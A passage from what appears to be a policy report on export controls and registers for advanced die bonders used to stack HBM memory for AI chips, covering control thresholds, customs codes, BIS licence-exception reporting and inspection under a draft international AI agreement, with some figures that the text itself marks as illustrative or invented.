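If nobody revises the threshold, ordinary bonders will cross it in about October 2029. The rule will then cover machines for everyday packages, just as the computer limits would have covered office desktops. Such numbers can stay on the list for a long time, as the old figure of ±10 micrometres for die bonders in 3B991 shows.

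At a scheduled yearly review in January 2029, officials would see ordinary bonders at 3.5 micrometres and could lower the threshold to 2.2. If BIS acted alone, the change could take effect well before October, but if it waited for other governments and they took fourteen months, it would take effect in March 2030, about five months late. Ordinary bonders would reach 2.2 in the middle of 2031, so officials would soon have to act again.

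The quality of a review depends on its evidence. In 2002 officials relied on forecasts from an industry that wanted a higher limit. A review of bonders should count machines that makers have delivered and customers have tested, because makers announce machines before either happens. The MATCH Act's yearly comparison with Chinese production also needs this kind of evidence.

A threshold set to expire after three years would end in January 2030, soon after it stopped separating memory-stacking bonders from ordinary ones. That timing is lucky, because the numbers are invented. A two-year term would end the control on memory-stacking bonders in January 2029, when they would still be more than twice as accurate as ordinary ones. Buyers who knew the expiry date could also postpone orders until the control ended.

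In December 2024 BIS put expiry dates on permissions instead, allowing certain exports of newly listed equipment under a temporary licence until the end of 2026. When a permission expires, the control becomes stricter unless officials act, whereas an expired threshold leaves no control. But officials can postpone these dates too, and in the same rule BIS gave one group of less sensitive items an extra year to avoid disrupting supply chains.

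In 2000, computer experts suggested tying the threshold to machines on sale, and GAO described two versions of the idea. Sandia National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, proposed setting the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor. Officials would check every six months which processors had reached mass production. Other experts wanted to require licences for any computer fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 most powerful.

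Both automatic thresholds in the table separate the two groups for all five years without a new rule. But a single new product could move the one based on the best hybrid bonder too far. If a company introduced a hybrid bonder accurate to 0.04 micrometres in January 2029, that threshold would drop from 2.3 to 1.2. This would release every new memory-stacking bonder at 1.5 from control, although nothing about those machines had changed. A threshold based on ordinary bonders is safer because it moves only when ordinary trade is about to be affected. But it would need reliable figures on accuracy and sales, and several makers publish neither.

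A government official objected in 2000 that the sales-based proposal ignored national security, and the same objection is a serious one for bonders. A bonder accurate to 2 micrometres can stack HBM4 today and will still be able to in 2030. The threshold based on ordinary bonders would release it from control during 2029, more than two years before ordinary bonders matched it.

BIS could set two tiers of control. In the first, any sale to a Chinese buyer of a bonder accurate to 3 micrometres or better would need a licence. In the second, for bonders accurate to between 3 and 6 micrometres, only sales to named buyers or for advanced uses would need one. A maker that offered a 3.1-micrometre bonder to avoid the first tier would still need a licence to sell it to a listed memory company. Most sales of ordinary bonders would continue without a licence.

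Even with the second tier, ordinary bonders would cross 3 micrometres in 2029, so BIS would still need the yearly review. But each revision would be less risky, because when officials lowered the strict threshold to 2.2, bonders between 2.2 and 3 would move to the second tier instead of leaving the list. The 2-micrometre machines that stack HBM4 would move there at a later review. BIS could then still refuse to license them for a company such as CXMT, while other Chinese buyers could import them freely.

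## What tracking does each definition allow?

When BIS moves a bonder to a looser tier or takes it off the list, it loses part of its record of where such machines go. Suppose Orrin sells its fictional D4 hybrid bonder to a packaging company abroad. The sale can produce a classification, a licence file, a customs declaration and an invoice. How much of this paperwork a government sees depends on how it defines the controlled machine.

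### The paper trail of one sale

Orrin first classifies the bonder, or asks BIS to do so under *Part 748*. Orrin needs an accuracy figure if the rule sets a threshold, but only a description if the rule names the type of machine. A company that decides its machine falls just outside a threshold keeps that judgement in its own files, so BIS may never learn that the machine exists.

If Orrin needs a licence, it has to tell BIS who is buying the machine and for what purpose. BIS can also demand performance data. For computers going to certain countries, applicants must state the computer's performance and attach specifications and brochures to support the figure, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations. A similar rule for bonders would give BIS an accuracy figure for every licensed machine, which an inspector could later compare with a new test.

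The customs declaration enters a government database before the machine leaves. BIS, the Census Bureau and the border agency can read these filings but the public can't, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The companies keep the invoice, which normally gives the model and price. It exists whether or not any control list describes the machine.

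Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check these documents against each other, then against shipping records and the buyer's receiving logs. They rate the effectiveness of such checks as low, because sellers can forge documents and buyers can hide behind obscure corporate structures. Export filings also total past shipments, not the equipment still at a site. If a factory receives ten bonders in 2027 and sells three to a neighbour in 2029, its filings will still show ten. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though BIS does require them, along with reports twice a year, from data centres it has approved in advance to receive AI chips.

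### Why customs codes can't pick out an advanced bonder

Customs declarations cover uncontrolled machines as well as controlled ones, but the codes in trade statistics are very broad. The international six-digit code 8486.40, listed in the UN Statistics Division's *HS, 2017*, covers machines for assembling chips, repairing lithography masks and moving wafers around a factory, so it can't be used to count bonders alone.

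Countries can add their own digits to this code. The table shows the tariff lines that most closely match a die bonder. The American line comes from Drip Capital, a trade finance company, and the South Korean ones come from Treayo's *Machines and apparatus specified in Note 11(c) to this Chapter*. The Southeast Asian line comes from Myanmar Trade Portal's *Die attach apparatus, tape automated bonders, wire bonders and encapsulation equipment* and belongs to the tariff code of the ASEAN countries, which include Singapore.

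| Tariff | Line | What shares the line with die bonders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8486.40.00.20 | All other machines for assembling chips |
| South Korea | 8486.40.20.10 | Wire bonders and tape bonders |
| South Korea | 8486.40.20.80 | Machines for washing wafers |
| ASEAN | 8486.40.20 | Wire bonders, encapsulation equipment and wafer-handling machines |

None of these lines specifies accuracy, so the D4 could fall under the same line as a machine that glues ordinary dies into packages. A note in USITC's *Section XVI*, part of the US tariff, describes die bonding equipment as machinery that "installs the die to the package by soldering or gluing". A hybrid bonder uses neither solder nor glue, but it would still fit the general US line for assembly machines.

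The declared value isn't enough to identify the machines. Suppose one line shows ten machines worth $6.1 million in total. At SemiAnalysis's 2022 prices, they could be two advanced thermocompression bonders at $1.25 million each and eight flip-chip bonders at $450,000 each, or four advanced bonders and six cheaper machines averaging about $183,000.

The tariff also divides a packaging line among several codes. In a US customs ruling reproduced in TariffLens' *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan*, officials put the saw under wafer manufacturing (8486.20) instead of assembly. Conversely, USITC's notes classify components as a single unit when they work together towards one defined function, so a system containing several bonders could enter the statistics as one machine.

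A customs code can be dedicated to specific tools. uktradeinfo's *Die attach apparatus and tape automated bonders for assembly of semiconductor devices* lists a British code for those two kinds of machine alone. However, the code probably records few modern bonders because it belongs to heading 8479, and under USITC's *Chapter 84*, a machine that matches heading 8486 goes there and in no other heading.

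A new customs line for hybrid bonders under 8486.40 would count every one that crossed the border, with or without a licence. Officials could then compare export and import records. If the Netherlands recorded 30 hybrid bonders leaving for a country that recorded only 26 arriving, and machines in transit didn't explain the gap, officials would know to look for the other four. A line for "bonders accurate to 3 micrometres or better" would be much harder to run, because customs officers can't measure accuracy at a port. Either line would give only totals, without serial numbers or addresses.

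### Counting memory stacks out and back

BIS already runs two schemes that track goods after export. One is the licence exception for HBM stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3, set out in BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. Exporters using this exception may not sell the stacks to distributors.

A packaging company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to their designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter, who compares the number of stacks inside them with the number sent. BIS (2024) explains that this lets the exporter confirm that no stacks were diverted.

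A gap of more than 1% between the stacks sent and the stacks returned is a red flag. Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 stacks and 9,850 come back inside chips. The gap is 1.5%, so the exporter may not forward the chips to their designer, or send more stacks to either company, until it resolves the gap. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the gap. The report gives the shipping date, the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved, the end use and the steps taken to resolve the gap.

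If 9,920 stacks had come back, the gap would have been 0.8% and the exporter would not have had to report it. A packaging company that handled a million stacks a year could therefore lose almost 10,000 without triggering a report, enough for about 1,250 AI chips with eight stacks each.

The count includes only stacks inside finished chips, so it misses those in chips that fail. Grunewald and Akula assume that three in ten packaged AI chips made in China don't work. If a packaging company threw those away, the count would be far more than 1% short even if nobody had stolen anything. The company would have to return the failed chips or document them well.

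This method would need changes to work for bonders, because a stack soon comes back inside a chip, while a bonder should stay in the factory for years. The exporter would have to compare the machines it shipped with those installed, and then each year with those still there. The method would also have to drop its 1% tolerance, because one missing machine in a factory with 50 bonders is 2%. The reports would need serial numbers, because with a count alone, an owner could sell an advanced bonder and put an old one in its place.

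### Following equipment into restricted factories

The other scheme is closer to the tracking a bonder needs. BIS's *§ 740.26 License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)* applies to certain factories on the Entity List that, according to BIS (2024), don't currently produce advanced chips. An exporter can sell these factories some equipment without applying for a licence if it sends BIS a series of reports.

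| When | What the exporter tells BIS |
|---|---|
| 45 days before shipment | Buyer's name and address, description of the item, price and expected shipping date |
| Within 30 days of installation | Buyer's name and address, description of the equipment and installation date |
| Every 1 February | Confirmation that the equipment is not producing advanced chips |
| Within one business day of learning of a change | That the item will now help produce advanced chips |

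The yearly confirmations continue for as long as the exporter services the equipment, and for at least five years after the last service.

This exception can already apply to bonders. It excludes equipment in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994, and none of those entries lists a bonder. A seller could therefore use it for a thermocompression bonder that stacks ordinary memory. Stacking HBM would probably violate the condition on advanced chips, because most HBM would count as advanced DRAM.

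Because of the exclusions, if BIS added bonders to 3B001 or 3B993, exporters could no longer use the exception for them, and its reporting rules would not cover new machines. To get the same reports, BIS would have to require them in each licence or create a new exception.

To follow bonders more widely, BIS would have to apply these terms to buyers outside this small group of factories. It would also have to require a serial number, which the current rule doesn't, and a yearly confirmation of where the machine is as well as what it does. A definition by type would make the reports easier to compare, because each exporter now describes the item in its own words. One might write "die bonder" where another gives the model and its accuracy.

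Export filings under the HBM exception carry the code C71, and those under the restricted-factory exception carry C72, so officials can identify every shipment made under either. A similar code for licensed bonders would let BIS count them without waiting for a change to the customs tariff.

### How much a missing bonder could make

Whether a gap in these records matters depends on what the missing machines could produce. For bonders that stack memory, the calculation is

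good stacks per year = bonders × dies placed per hour × running hours × share of stacks that work ÷ memory dies per stack

The table shows this calculation for one bonder. The highest speed is Besi's maximum for its stacked-memory bonder, and the middle speed is the low end of SemiAnalysis's range for thermocompression tools. The lowest speed, the running hours and the share of stacks that work are assumptions. The last row uses Grunewald and Akula's figures of eight stacks per AI chip and a 70% yield in final packaging.

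| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies placed per hour | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Running hours per year | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory dies per stack | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Share of stacks that work | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Good stacks per year | 30,000 | 200,000 | 950,000 |
| Working AI chips per year | 2,600 | 17,500 | 83,000 |

In the middle case, the bonder places 3 million dies a year, which make 250,000 twelve-die stacks. Of those stacks, 200,000 work, enough for 25,000 AI chips, and 17,500 of the chips survive final packaging.

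Grunewald and Akula estimate that China could produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Their arithmetic works only if each "die" means a finished stack. Making 7 million stacks would take 234 bonders in the low case, 35 in the middle case and 8 in the high case.

| Missing bonders | AI chips per year, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
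| 1 | 2,600 | 17,500 | 83,000 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 87,500 | 416,000 |
| 20 | 52,500 | 350,000 | 1.7 million |

Five missing bonders could thus add about 2% to China's estimated output in the low case, about 14% in the middle case and about two thirds in the high case. These are upper limits, because extra bonders raise a factory's output only if its existing bonders are fully used and it has enough memory dies to stack and processors to go with them.

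A factory with 20 bonders could plausibly make anything from 600,000 to 19 million stacks a year. The high estimate is 32 times the low one, so inspectors can't detect a false declaration of output from a count of machines alone. They could narrow this range greatly by reading how many dies each bonder has placed and examining the product to see how many dies go into a stack. Only the share of stacks that work would then be uncertain, and the high estimate would be 1.6 times the low one.

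### Registers under an international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would control sales of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" both within and between member countries, so it would cover bonders that are never exported. It defines the term as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, including advanced packaging equipment, and leaves the full list to an annex.

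Every sale of AI chip equipment would need the consensus of a council whose initial members are the United States and China, while members could freely trade equipment for other advanced chips. If the annex named all hybrid bonders, a camera-sensor factory in a member country would need both governments' agreement to buy one. The draft is stricter about equipment than about AI chips because the chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them after its country leaves the agreement.

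Most proposals pay more attention to chips than to chipmaking equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that six would track chip production but only two include export controls on the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible today. They think tracking the equipment as well as the chips would help if much less computing power became enough to break an agreement, because such factories would then be easier to build.

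Proposals for tracking chips offer a model for a register of bonders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers and suppliers report volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, which could audit them without warning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes giving each chip an identifier that lasts from fabrication to destruction, as in nuclear material accounting.

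Under American nuclear rules, such accounting includes an initial inventory, reports of each change and regular status reports, according to the eCFR. Under eCFR's *§ 75.44 Timing of advance notification*, operators give at least 20 days' notice before preparing material for export or for a transfer inside the country, and 12 days before unpacking an import. Bonder owners could follow the same pattern, reporting every sale, move, upgrade and scrapping.

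Inspectors would then check the register on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inventory audits and checks of plants' claimed capacity in its plan for factory inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also combines equipment restrictions with inspections.

A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence that a machine is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying the labels and serial numbers of real ones. Someone inspecting a bonder should therefore have it place some dies. For routine checks, an auditor could use live video to direct factory staff to particular machines and ask them to hold up a code.

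It may be easier to count new bonders at the plants that build them. The draft treaty cites a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty. Under that treaty, inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Only a few companies make advanced bonders, so inspectors could count most new machines by watching a few plant gates.

### A broad register or a narrow list

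The table compares a register of all thermocompression and hybrid bonders with a list limited to die bonders accurate to 3 micrometres or better.

| | All bonders of the named types | Only bonders accurate to 3 µm or better |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Includes machines with understated accuracy | Misses those machines, and less accurate ones used for coarse stacks |
| Cost | More machines and owners | Fewer entries, but each needs a test result |
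| Commercial secrecy | Shows how many machines each factory has | Shows fewer machines, but also how accurate they are |
| Inspection | Identify the machine and check its serial number | Measure its accuracy as well |

The broad register should be manageable. Hybrid bonders are still few, and Yole's sales figures for thermocompression bonders imply only about 430 machines in 2025 at SemiAnalysis's 2022 price. Hanmi's sales records would cover much of the market for memory bonders, since TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) puts the company's share of thermocompression bonders for HBM3E at 90%. Komachine's *Hanmi Semiconductor* reports more than 320 customers across all the company's machines, a number that a small office could handle.

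The register would grow, however. Financial News (2026) reports that Hanmi is spending another 130 billion won on an eighth plant to meet demand for bonders and other equipment. The register would also take in more ordinary production. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils World’s First BOC COB Bonder* describes a machine for stacked graphics memory and business storage drives that is based on Hanmi's thermocompression design. Officials would have to decide whether to include this machine. New models also appear quickly. Hanmi showed three new bonders at a single exhibition in Shanghai, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026).

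The narrow list would reduce paperwork but make each inspection longer. Testing 50 bonders with 200 placements each would take ten hours of machine time and leave 10,000 positions to measure. Inspectors could test a random sample, but if two of the 50 machines had false accuracy figures, a sample of ten would have a 36% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 25 would have a 76% chance. Checking all 50 serial numbers would be far quicker than testing placements.

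Small machines matter more to a register than to an export control. At the middle case's yields, a laboratory bonder that places twelve dies an hour for 2,000 hours a year could supply the memory for about 140 working AI chips. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A register that left out hand-loaded machines could therefore miss enough capacity to help build a cluster above that limit, although the owner would still need memory dies and processors.

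Secrecy may be the hardest problem to settle. A rival who knew how many bonders a factory had could estimate its HBM capacity with the formula above. Besi already won't name the customer that has 30 of its hybrid bonders. The body running the register could show addresses and serial numbers only to its inspectors and give other governments only national totals, but companies would have to trust it not to leak the details.

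### Machines without an export record

Even a well-kept register can become outdated when a machine is resold, because the licence file names the original buyer. US law still applies to controlled goods resold abroad, but Avellar and Grunewald think that tracking chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical unless other governments cooperate. Tracking bonders would face the same problem.

A technical threshold makes resale harder to track. Suppose wear worsens a bonder's accuracy from 2 to 3.5 micrometres. Its owner could argue that the machine no longer meets the 3-micrometre definition and sell it without a licence, and the buyer could recalibrate it. A definition by type avoids this argument because wear doesn't change a hybrid bonder's type. The register should also record when an owner scraps a machine and what happens to the parts.

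Servicing records help show where a machine is after the sale. While servicing it, the maker's engineers could check the serial numbers of its stage and bonding head as well as the nameplate. A factory with eight registered bonders that orders replacement heads for twelve would warrant a visit. But the maker's records stop if the owner hires another company to service the machine or trains its own technicians.

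Domestic sales leave no export record for inspectors to start from. In China, machines sold domestically include NAURA's hybrid bonders and a thermocompression bonder from PrecisioNext, which TrendForce described in May 2025 as unproven in mass production. An agreement would therefore have to require bonder makers in every member country to declare what they build and admit inspectors.

Machines sold before a rule are just as hard to find. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis finding that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Each country would have to declare an initial inventory of these machines, which inspectors could compare with the makers' old sales records. Suppose those records show 400 bonders sold to a country that declares 385 in use and proves that it scrapped nine. The six unaccounted for could supply memory for about 105,000 AI chips a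 year in the middle case.

Chinese companies also stockpiled finished memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require companies to comply until 31 December. According to Grunewald and Akula, Chinese buyers acquired 7 million Samsung stacks that month, after buying 6 million earlier. That is enough for about 1.6 million Huawei AI chips. Huawei can use those stacks without bonding any memory dies itself, so inspectors would need an inventory of finished stacks as well as a register of bonders.
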